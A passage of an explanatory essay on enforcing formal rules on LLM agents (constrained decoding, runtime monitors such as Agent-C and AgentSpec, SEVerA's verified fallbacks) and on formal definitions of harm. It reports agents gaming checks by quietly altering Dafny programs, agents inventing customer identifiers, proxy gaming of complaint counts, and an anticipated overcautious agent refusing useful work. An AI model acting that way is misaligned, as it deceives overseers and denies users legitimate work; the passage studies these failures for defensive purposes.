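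Clarkson and Schneider analyse a similar requirement, that the mean response time over all of a system's runs be at most one second. This is a hyperproperty, and no finite set of runs can refute it, because enough fast runs could always bring the mean down. The same is true of a requirement that error rates be equal, so in practice a developer has to estimate the rates from a sample and accept some statistical error.

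Another option is to replace the average with a stricter rule that applies to every case. Clarkson and Schneider note that a cap on the maximum response time in each run would be a safety property. For the spam rule, the owner could forbid the agent to discard any email from a registered customer. A checker can apply that rule to each decision. The rule keeps both error rates at zero for those customers, but it doesn't protect people who write for the first time.

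Even a complete list of the agent's possible runs would not be enough to check the loss rule. Suppose an email asks a customer to pay an invoice into a certain bank account. The email is routine if the account belongs to the supplier, but the customer loses the whole sum if it belongs to a fraudster. To predict what the email would cause, a checker would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment.

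The owner could instead require the account details in an email to match those in the company's records. Kamath and colleagues' refund policy similarly guards against fraud by comparing payment methods, without predicting what a customer will do. A substitute like this needs only one output and a database, but it covers only the kind of loss its designer had in mind. An email with the correct account details could still contain investment advice that ruins the person who follows it.

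## How can every output be made to pass, whatever the model does?

After turning the rules into predicates that a program can check, an owner still has to make the agent obey them. Prompts like SAHOO's can't guarantee obedience, so the guarantee has to come from software around the model that controls what gets delivered. That software can restrict the model while it writes or inspect each action before it takes effect. It can also keep an acceptable answer in reserve for when the model fails to produce one.

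### Restricting the model as it writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate decoding step picks one. Constrained decoding changes only the decoding step. Before the pick, a program removes every token that can't lead to a valid output. For example, if the output must be an arithmetic expression and the model has written `(3 +`, the next token can be a number or an opening parenthesis, but not a closing parenthesis, even if the model assigns it a high probability.

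The method suits rules about form. Banerjee and colleagues point out that it rarely goes beyond grammar and simple conditions such as variable names or types. It also needs access to the model's decoding, which companies hosting closed models don't provide. It can make answers worse too, because the model has no room to work through the problem first if every token has to belong to the final expression.

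A 2025 method called CRANE lets the model reason freely before the constrained part begins. On a set of math word problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 38.3% to 44.7%. About one answer in 50 still broke the grammar. CRANE ensures only that the text so far could begin a valid expression, so an expression that stops early can pass at every step and still be invalid.

### Checking actions before they run

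An agent acts through tools, so a monitor can sit between the model and the tools. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a system that does this for agents built on LangChain, a widely used framework. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For the email agent, the trigger could be a refund command, the predicate could compare payment methods, and the enforcement action could reject the command. Users can write the predicate as code or have a language model write it. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot must not throw valuable things into the garbage.

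Most defences that come with today's agents apply such rules to one call at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Rules applied this way miss harm split across several calls. A monitor that reads the whole trace can catch it, but the paper adds that the monitor needs a trustworthy record of where each piece of data came from.

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues used to enforce authentication and refund rules, checks the whole trace. The designer writes rules with operators such as Before and After. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy every rule. The call goes ahead only if the solver finds one. If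 the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call. This may block some valid calls, but it ensures that a timeout never allows a call that breaks the rules.

Agent-C has to consider how a run might continue because of rules such as "after opening a file, close it". A checker that required full compliance at every step would never let the agent open a file, because the file would not yet be closed. Agent-C allows the agent to open the file and checks again when the agent tries to finish. If the file is still open, the run ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with the rules, but their theorem does not cover runs that end in the error state.

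With an open-weight model, Agent-C works inside the decoding step. It discards the rejected part of a call and lets the model continue from the last acceptable point. With a closed model, it has to request the whole call again. In a test with Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, both methods gave full compliance, but the agent completed 42.1% of tasks when Agent-C worked inside decoding and 36.5% when it requested whole calls again. If the permitted attempts run out, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that only records an error message. This substitute makes the guarantee independent of the model, because a model that proposed only forbidden calls would otherwise leave Agent-C with nothing to run.

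Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules. With three sizes of Qwen3 model, AgentSpec kept agents compliant on only 65–86% of ordinary tasks. They explain that such monitors cannot express conditions on the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order. They built a rival system and may not have written the best possible AgentSpec rules, but a monitor with this limitation can follow every rule exactly and still miss violations.

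### Retrying, with a prepared answer in reserve

SEVerA, the system that Banerjee and colleagues built, extends the idea of a substitute from tool calls to any output. It wraps each call to a model in a procedure called a formally guarded generative model:

1. A prompting program builds a prompt from the input.
2. The model responds, and another program extracts the final answer and drops the reasoning.
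3. A checker tests the answer against a contract for that particular call. If the answer passes, the procedure returns it.
4. If the answer fails, the procedure adds the conditions that were false to the next prompt and the model tries again, up to five times in all.
5. If all five answers fail, a fallback program that contains no model supplies the answer.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates from a source and keeping only those that pass a test. The procedure needs only the model's text, so it works with closed models and doesn't limit how long the model can reason before answering.

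The fallback must satisfy the contract on every valid input, and SEVerA requires a proof of this before accepting it. SEVerA writes fallbacks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove programs correct. Fallbacks can be simple. One guarded call must add annotations to a program without otherwise changing it, and its fallback returns the program with no annotations. Another must return a number between two limits, and its fallback moves any number outside them to the nearer limit.

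### Finding a good agent among the compliant ones

An agent usually makes several model calls and combines the results, while the owner's contract applies to the final output. SEVerA therefore searches for a whole program f that solves this problem:

> maximize (1/|D|) × Σₓ R(x, f(x)) over the examples x in D,
> subject to ∀x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

D is a set of training examples and R is the reward for an output. SEVerA splits the work into four stages:

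- **Ideation.** A language model called the planner proposes guarded calls that suit the task, each with its own contract, prompting program and fallback.
- **Search.** The planner writes a candidate agent in Dafny that uses those calls.
- **Verification.** Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the candidate satisfies the owner's contract, using only the contracts of the guarded calls and of the other components. If the proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again.
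- **Learning.** If the model's weights are accessible, SEVerA can adjust them to raise the reward and to make answers pass their contracts more often.

SEVerA then runs the agent on the examples, shows the planner where the agent scored badly, and starts another round. At the end, it returns the verified agent with the highest reward.

In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the task is to recover the formula y = √(1.23x), for x ≥ 0, from noisy data. The owner doesn't know the formula but knows that y is at least x^0.8 when x is below 1 and at least √x when x is above 1. One candidate was the straight line ax + b, in which guarded calls to small neural networks could set a and b to any values from 0 to 1. The verifier rejected it because a and b could both be 0, which would put the line below the bounds.

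Another candidate was a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice within those ranges is acceptable because x^d is at least x^0.8 when x is below 1 and at least √x when x is above 1, and multiplying by a cannot reduce the result, since a is at least 1. The verifier accepted this candidate before anyone trained the networks. Training then gave a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which almost exactly reproduces the true formula.

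### Why retraining cannot break the guarantee

The same reasoning applies when the guarded component is a large language model. Let θ stand for the model's weights. Whatever θ is, a guarded call returns either an answer that the checker passed or the fallback's answer. The first satisfies the contract because the checker is sound, and the second satisfies it because the verifier has proved that it does. The weights affect how often each case occurs and how good the answer is, but not whether the contract holds. The proof for the whole agent relies only on the contracts, so it also holds for all weights:

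> A ⇒ ∀θ ∀x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(θ, x))

A stands for the assumptions about the checkers and other components that the user supplies. This theorem fully covers the "for every input" clause and partly covers the "for every version" clause. If version 8 differs from version 7 only in its weights, the proof for version 7 also applies to version 8, even if the new weights are much worse or an attacker chose them. If version 8 has different agent code, it needs a new proof, and SEVerA requires one for each candidate. SEVerA also requires a proof that the agent finishes, so an agent cannot satisfy its contract by running forever, as Hoare's division program could.

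The theorem covers only the agents that SEVerA returns. On 2 of 35 formula-recovery tasks, SEVerA found no candidate it could verify, so it returned nothing.

### Four tasks, no violations

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on formula recovery and three tasks for language models. In program verification, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make Dafny programs provable by adding only annotations. In symbolic math, an agent based on Qwen3-8B had to turn word problems into expressions that follow a fixed grammar. In customer service, another Qwen3-8B agent handled airline and retail requests from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. Agent-C's checker defined the contract for every tool call in this task. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks that each agent completed. A Dafny program counts only if the agent changed nothing except the annotations.

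| Test set | Model alone | Best earlier method | SEVerA without the contract | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 97.0 |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 89.1 |
| GSM-Symbolic (math) | 38.3 | 44.7 | – | 66.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 11.3 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 53.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 13.2 | 39.4 | 44.7 | 52.6 |

SEVerA never violated a contract on the held-out tasks. In formula recovery, one established method broke the known bounds on 63% of the tasks and another on 31–34%. On the airline requests, the model alone violated policy in 68.4% of conversations, and SEVerA's search without the contract did so in 25.5%. SEVerA's zero violations are expected from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the software works as described in the proof.

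The performance figures are the real empirical finding, but they come from small samples. The airline set has 50 tasks, ten of which SEVerA used for training, so its lead over Agent-C amounts to about five tasks. On the math problems, its lead over CRANE is about ten problems, and the comparison is uneven because SEVerA fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for this task. Without fine-tuning, it scored 53.2%.

### How often the fallback answers

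If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, all five fail with probability (1 − p)^5. At p = 0.6 this is 0.4^5, or about 1%. At p = 0.1 it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the fallback would supply most of the answers. Cutting the fallback's share to 1% would then take 44 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a model always passes on half its inputs and passes with probability 0.2 on the rest. Its average pass rate is still 0.6, but all five attempts fail on 33% of the hard inputs, so the fallback answers 16% of all inputs instead of 1%. Feedback between attempts helps. When Banerjee and colleagues stopped telling the model which conditions it had failed, the fallback's share of HumanEvalDafny answers rose from 5.1% to 9.1%, and the score fell from 97.0% to 88.8%.

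The fallback supplied the final answer on 2.1% of math problems, 7.9% of DafnyBench programs, 15.6% of retail requests and 21.6% of airline requests. These answers all satisfy the contract, but few are useful. The math fallback returns "0", which is a valid expression but was never the right answer. The Dafny fallback returns the program unannotated, which is enough only if the program needed no annotations. The customer-service fallback transfers the customer to a human, which may be sensible, but an agent that always did this would complete about 5% of the tasks.

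An agent that always used its fallback would never commit a violation, so counting violations cannot show whether a self-improving system's model has become worse. If retraining reduced p to almost zero, the count would stay at zero while the outputs became worthless. Operators should therefore also track how often the system uses the fallback.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, got a much less encouraging result on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They ran 2,970 conversations with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller GLM-4-9B. In one arrangement, a verifier, which was the same model as the agent but with a different prompt, checked each action against a list of safety rules before it ran. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could revise, but after three rejections the last proposal ran anyway.

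The verifier did best with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where it blocked 94.1% of noncompliant actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues treat this as evidence that blocking individual actions does not make a whole task safe, but they warn that the evidence comes from a single, unreplicated study.

The tax that Sah and colleagues measured was mostly in computation, since planning and checking multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. Verification hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of the retail tasks, none of them safely. With the verifier, it completed 21.5% of the tasks, but only 0.6% safely.

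Most of the retail violations were invented identifiers. In one conversation, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the tool accepted it. GPT-OSS-20B used invented identifiers in 93.7% of its retail conversations. The verifier had instructions to approve every customer lookup, because an agent cannot identify anyone without one. The 94.1% figure can therefore hardly include these violations, which a separate program found afterwards. A single invented identifier made the whole conversation count as unsafe, even if the agent later identified the customer properly.

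Letting the last proposal through after three rejections had little effect on the success rates. Only 28 conversations reached that point, and counting them all as failures barely changed the results. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier that has not already appeared in the trace. That rule is a safety property in the technical sense, and a monitor like Agent-C could enforce it.

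### Why the two studies disagree

Model size does not explain the difference. Qwen3-8B, which ran SEVerA's customer-service agent, is smaller than either model in the verifier-tax study and behaved just as badly without constraints.

The difference in checkers explains much more. Sah and colleagues relied on a language model's judgement, while SEVerA used Agent-C's exact checker. Kamath and colleagues compared both approaches on the same retail tasks with Qwen3-32B. The agent completed 25.5% of tasks compliantly with no monitor, 9.6% with DynaGuard (a language model that acts as judge), 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. An unreliable monitor can therefore be worse than no monitor. On the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with the same model.

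The agents also differed in what they did after a rejection. SEVerA's planner had the rules while designing the agent, so it could write recovery steps in advance. For example, if the checker blocks a change to a reservation, the agent next prompts the model to fetch the reservation details first and check the fare class. Sah and colleagues' agents received a reason for each rejection but no such plan. They completed the task in only 6–26% of the conversations in which the verifier intervened.

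Whether blocking an action helps also depends on how the action would have affected the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that exact checks on tool calls can raise the success rate when a forbidden action would silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to complete. But skipping authentication leaves the records intact and gets the agent to the goal sooner, so blocking it lowers the success rate unless the agent then asks the customer to prove who they are.

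Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for any unguarded model, some compliant agent earns at least as much reward on the training examples. The proof replaces each of the model's violations with the fallback's answer. Each replacement increases the reward because the proof assumes that every compliant output is scored above every violation. A business that cares only about closed tickets would use a different reward, and the constraint could lower that reward.

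Scoring does not fully explain SEVerA's gains. On HumanEvalDafny, Banerjee and colleagues also reported a score that counts every program the verifier accepted, including those the agent had altered. Adding the contract raised that score too, from 88.9% to 97.0%. They suggest that the contract rules out shortcuts, so the search focuses on strategies that solve the task. This is plausible for Dafny, where altering the program is an easy way to obtain a proof. In customer service, the contract added 4 points on retail and 8 on airline, but most of the improvement over the model alone came from the search.

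### What people have to supply

The soundness theorem begins with A, the assumptions about the components that the user supplies. SEVerA assumes, without verifying, that each component meets its contract and always finishes. It also assumes that Dafny's translator converts the verified agent into Python correctly. Agent-C similarly assumes that the tool developers' functions for looking up facts are correct and that no other process changes the data.

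A false assumption can make a valid proof worthless. For the customer-service agent, SEVerA's users state as an axiom that transferring a customer to a human always complies with policy. Suppose an airline allowed transfers only during office hours, and its checker enforced that rule. The axiom would be false, and a transfer at midnight would violate the policy even though the verifier had approved the fallback. Contradictory axioms let the verifier prove any claim.

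People therefore have to write the checkers well, make sure they express what the owner meant, and keep them out of reach of the system they constrain. The Dafny task shows why checkers must be well written. Agents based on leading models had learned to make programs easier to verify by quietly changing a variable's starting value. Earlier checkers, which compared programs as strings of text, missed such changes and counted the results as successes. SEVerA's checker compares the grammatical structure of the original and altered programs and rejects these changes. With one of the older checkers, SEVerA could still have proved its agents compliant and reported no violations while they went on altering the programs.

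## Can harm and other open-ended ideas be written as predicates?

Checking account details in the email agent's messages against the company's records prevents only one kind of loss. A single predicate that ruled out all harm would cover every kind. The best-known rule of this sort is the first of the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to "allow a human being to come to harm" through inaction. The Second Law makes robots obey people unless an order conflicts with the First Law, and the Third makes them protect themselves unless that conflicts with either of the others.

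Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* recounts an Asimov story in which a robot is ordered to fetch selenium but threatened by gas. Its laws conflict, so it circles endlessly until the humans put themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law. A programmer would get stuck sooner, on the word "harm" in that law. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) points out that nobody can give a machine the First Law unless the machine shares our concepts of injury and harm.

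### An early attempt, for software that deletes files

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to build part of the law into a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In one of their scenarios, a software agent has orders to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. Their main construct, `dont-disturb(C)`, forbids the agent to make a condition C false at any point in its plan:

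> ∀j ∀θ: W₀ ⊨ Cθ ⇒ Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

W₀ is the state of the world before the plan starts and Wⱼ is the state after step j. The symbol θ stands for a choice of particular things, such as the file `paper.tex`, to fill the variables in C, and ⊨ means that the condition on its right holds in the state on its left. To protect files without a backup, the user writes:

> dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

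This means that anything that is on tape or exists as a file must stay that way. Before the planner adds the command that deletes `paper.tex`, it works out when the deletion would break the constraint, which is when the file is not on tape. It then has four possible responses:

- **Disavow.** Go ahead if the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing.
- **Confront.** If the action has the bad effect only in certain circumstances, make sure those circumstances do not arise.
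- **Evade.** Add a step that removes the conflict, such as copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse.** Drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

For `paper.tex`, only evading and refusing are possible, because the file exists and the command always deletes it.

A weaker construct, `restore(C)`, lets the agent break a condition as long as it repairs the condition by the end of the plan. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again, unless the user's goal requires otherwise. `dont-disturb` overrides the user's orders, which override `restore`.

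The agent must avoid adding violations but need not fix those that existed when it started. Any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is therefore consistent, because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. This makes enforcement easier, but it leaves out the part of the First Law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would prevent violations by "Sam" or by "everyone". They foresaw that such an agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

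Neither construct defines harm, so the user has to list the conditions worth protecting. The planner is also designed for settings where it has all the relevant information, nobody else changes anything, and every action has a predictable effect. Weld and Etzioni called their paper "a call to arms" and left open whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm.

### A causal definition, clause by clause

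Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define the word itself. They start from a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that describe how some variables determine others. One variable, O, is the outcome for the person concerned. A utility function u gives each outcome a value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility d sets the level that the person could reasonably expect. An action x harms the person if there are an outcome o and an alternative action x′ for which two clauses hold:

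- **H1.** u(o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2.** Doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The action caused a worse outcome in place of a better one.

The action *strictly* harms the person if a third clause also holds:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under x′. The alternative would not have turned out even worse.

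H2 depends on the word "caused", which has a definition of its own:

- **AC1.** Both x and o actually happened.
- **AC2.** For some set W of other variables, if x′ had replaced x while everything in W kept its actual value, o′ would have happened instead of o.
- **AC3.** No part of x is superfluous.

If W is empty, AC2 is the everyday test of whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Suppose the email agent sends Ana an invoice with a fraudster's account number, and she pays 5,000 into it. The email strictly harmed her because she is worse off than she could expect (H1), she would have kept her money without the email (H2), and not sending it would not have been worse for her (H3).

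### Three hard cases

Omissions are hard because failing to help someone is usually not the same as harming them. Consider a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. Beckers and colleagues observe that people in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, would probably say that the diner harmed the waiter, while people in a country without that custom would not. The causal model and the utilities are the same in both countries, and H2 holds in both because the waiter would have been better off with the tip. Only the default differs, so H1 holds in the United States and fails in the other country, and a checker would need to know the local custom to evaluate it.

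Other harms would have happened anyway. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died even without the bombing, so the bombing does no harm under the everyday test. AC2 gives the intuitive answer by holding fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. With that fact fixed and no bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

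The last case concerns a dispute over the baseline. A self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. With a default utility of 1, H1 holds. H2 holds too, because Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, holding fixed that it did not hit the stationary car.

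The manufacturer allowed the car only two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would have led to the worse crash, so H3 fails and the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could also have alerted him, and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If his model is right, that alternative leaves him unhurt, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the argument, but their definition shows that the two sides disagree over which actions were available to the car.

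The car example also shows why a designer could not simply adopt "never cause harm" as a predicate. On the manufacturer's model, steering into the fence harms Bob, and doing nothing harms him more. A gate that rejected every harmful action would reject both options, and no fallback could satisfy the contract. "Never cause strict harm" permits steering into the fence, but only if the manufacturer's list of options is complete.

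### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, replace the default utility with a default action. They measure the harm of an action a, in context x with outcome y, by asking how much better off the person would have been under the default action ā:

> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility. The "max" stops cases where the default would have been worse from cancelling out cases where it would have been better.

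The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 does no harm, because every patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of patients would have survived untreated and a fifth of those are allergic.

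A hospital could turn expected harm into a predicate, such as "expected harm is below 0.01", and check it before acting. Beckers and colleagues' qualitative definition is harder to use this way because it applies to a known situation with a definite outcome. No record of actions and outcomes would be enough to check the hospital's predicate, because a patient whom treatment 2 killed and a patient whom it failed to save can leave identical records. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on context, action and outcome will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how outcomes arise. Avoiding harm reliably therefore requires a causal model.

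Each team has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm by Richens and colleagues' measure, even though the patient was harmed. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right default here is "no treatment".

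Richens and colleagues' own counterexample is an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because there is no rescue, and a second would have shot him if there had been one. Under AC2, the analysis can hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier even though a rescue would not have saved him. Richens and colleagues also object to the measure in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the sequel by Beckers and colleagues. The measure assigns harm to treatment 1 because some patients who die after it would have lived with treatment 2.

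Richens and colleagues describe two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but many would hesitate to say that Alice did. Richens and colleagues conclude that whether someone caused harm has no single answer until the person asking decides which causal paths count. The two definitions are precise and useful, but a person has to supply the model, the utilities and the baseline, and much of the disagreement about harm is about those inputs.

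### Four obstacles

Vagueness is the most familiar obstacle. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call harm a vague predicate because people dispute whether anyone was harmed in borderline cases. For example, a blunt email might slightly upset its reader, and no exact degree of upset marks the start of harm. A program can still give an answer if its designer sets a cautious cut-off that counts every borderline case as harmful. This is often tolerable, but it fails when every available option is borderline.

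Applying even a precise definition would require facts about the world, such as who owns the bank account on an invoice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a chatbot's advice can do harm through complicated chains of events, so checking it would require a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid a chatbot from giving advice it believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

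More facts would not settle disagreements about values. Beckers and colleagues mention a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. Two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree on whether the default is a longer life or an end to suffering. A predicate has to use one default or the other. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that societies should set acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation, which would give the choice some legitimacy, though not everyone would agree with it.

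The remaining obstacle appears when designers replace harm with a proxy, something that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number of customer complaints may be a fair guide to how badly the email agent treats people, but the agent could learn to lower that number by making the complaints form hard to find, without treating anyone better.

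A capable system makes this worse. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the replies that pass a predicate still misleads the customer, and that misleading replies earn the most money. An agent that sends the first passing reply misleads customers 0.1% of the time. An agent that drafts 1,000 passing replies and sends the most profitable one misleads them about 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one draft is misleading. With 5,000 drafts, the chance is over 99%, even though the predicate and the share of misleading replies that pass it are the same.

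Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which the specification itself exerts no further pressure. This is an advantage of predicates over rewards. But the pressure in the example comes from the profit motive, and a self-improving system that keeps whichever version earns most applies the same pressure to every gap in its specification. Richens and colleagues found a medical parallel in a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. A dose lower than the one that maximized average benefit gave up 2% of the benefit and avoided 90% of the expected harm.

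### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that the failure is a matter of mathematics and that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O be the true classification of every situation as harmful or not, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is to someone who has not consulted the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that some always remains:

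> I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof sketch has two premises:

1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A complete specification would require I(O; I) = H(O), which would mean that the specification fully determines O.

Since the premises contradict each other if a complete specification exists, Young concludes that none does.

Premise 2 is standard information theory, as long as I stands for the specification's verdicts on a random selection of situations. (A fixed text has no mutual information with anything.) The argument depends on Premise 1, which is false as a general claim. Python's grammar is external to the coding agent, because the language's developers decide it, yet the parser in the agent's checker classifies every file correctly. If half of all files are grammatical, H(O) is one bit, and the parser's verdicts provide all of it.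 A specification only needs to give the right verdict in each case, which it can do even if, like the map Young compares it to, it cannot contain everything about its territory.

The argument therefore needs a premise about harm in particular. Young offers semantic entropy, which measures how widely people's interpretations of a word c vary:

> H(S_c) = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

P(m) is the share of interpretations that give the word the meaning m. If half of people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee agreement with O if the semantic entropy is above zero. In support, Young argues that O must then have positive entropy, so the specification must fall short of O. The last step is a mistake, because a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and an accurate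 record of the toss captures all of it.

Disagreement is also a reason to doubt that there is a single true O. If people mean different things by "harm", no specification can match all of their meanings, however much information it contains. A legislature could pick one meaning and write it down, but some people would still object to the choice.

A weaker version of Young's argument still holds. Confirming that a specification of harm is complete requires an independent standard to test it against, and anyone who had a usable standard could make it the specification. Young describes a robot that follows all its rules but causes psychological harm. Its makers can reply that the specification is still "correct" because psychological harm was not one of their categories. This is a good reason to distrust any claim of completeness, but it doesn't prove that completeness is impossible. Young accepts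 that critics could challenge the proof's assumptions and that sorting every situation into harmful or harmless is a simplification.

Even a valid proof would matter less for safety than it appears, because it would rule out only a checker that is both sound and complete for harm. A sound checker that rejects many harmless outputs would still be possible. Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger. But a checker that rejects every output has a ratio of zero, even though it never passes a harmful one.

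Young's later *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) restates the conclusion about harm and develops physical limits on AI systems that hold whatever the software does. *The Specification Trap* (2025) instead attributes the problem to designers treating a specification as finished. On that view, people can usefully formalize values if they keep revising the result. Revision would help with forms of harm that nobody foresaw, but it would also let somebody weaken the specification.

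### Forbidding more than harm

A conservative predicate is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so it rules out some harmless outputs to be sure of ruling out the harmful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose combining specifications with world models and mathematical proof, give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper, describes a more ambitious checker in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. It would compare every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it into a cell.

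This check doesn't require predicting the course of a disease. But it would block some useful gene therapies, as Ammann acknowledges, and it depends on an accurate model of how proteins interact. It covers only infection, so it would miss a DNA sequence that codes for a poison. Conservative predicates give certainty only about the harms that someone has listed.

Ammann also suggests checking whether a system can recover, which is easier than checking whether it is safe. For example, an advanced controller might run a power grid with a simpler backup controller standing by. The checker confirms only that the backup could still return the grid to a safe state, and it switches to the backup before that stops being true. Engineers have to define the safe states, but for a grid they can use ranges of voltage and frequency and don't need a theory of harm. The method is much less useful for irreversible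 actions, such as telling a customer a secret.

Conservative predicates are safe only when rejecting an output is harmless. That is usually true of a DNA order or a software patch, but it was not true of Bob's car. It is also not true in Young's example of an AI system in an emergency ward that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, because blocking both choices leaves all six untreated.

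### Letting a model interpret the word

Another approach is to keep the logic exact and let a neural network decide what some of the terms mean. A rule for a self-driving car might be:

> G (pedestrian(z) → distance(z) > 2 metres)

The logic supplies "always" and "if", while a network trained on images classifies objects as pedestrians. A proof that the car obeys this rule therefore covers only what the network labels as a pedestrian. If the network fails to recognize a person in a wheelchair, the car can hit that person without breaking the rule. This arrangement still has an advantage over using a network to assess the whole situation, because engineers know which part can be wrong and can test it separately.

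A network could learn "harmful" from human judgements, as it learns "pedestrian", but the task is harder. People mostly agree on what a pedestrian is, so those labels are easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data about people's preferences fit several reward functions equally well, even with unlimited data, and that many learning methods are sensitive to their assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences. A system that searches for profitable outputs will also find ones that the learned predicate misclassifies, as the calculation for misleading replies shows.

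The designer can also leave the whole rule in ordinary language and have a model apply it, as SAHOO does for its ethical constraints. Beckers and colleagues argued in 2022 that autonomous systems need a formal definition of harm because they lack people's informal understanding of it. Language models have weakened that argument, because a current model can tell that a missing tip matters more in Chicago than in Tokyo without anyone supplying a default utility.

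Human agreements rely on the same kind of understanding. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI alignment with employment and other relationships in which no contract can cover every contingency. People fill the gaps by drawing on structures outside the contract, and the paper proposes building AI that can do the same. A model that interprets "do no harm" as a sensible person would is a step in that direction.

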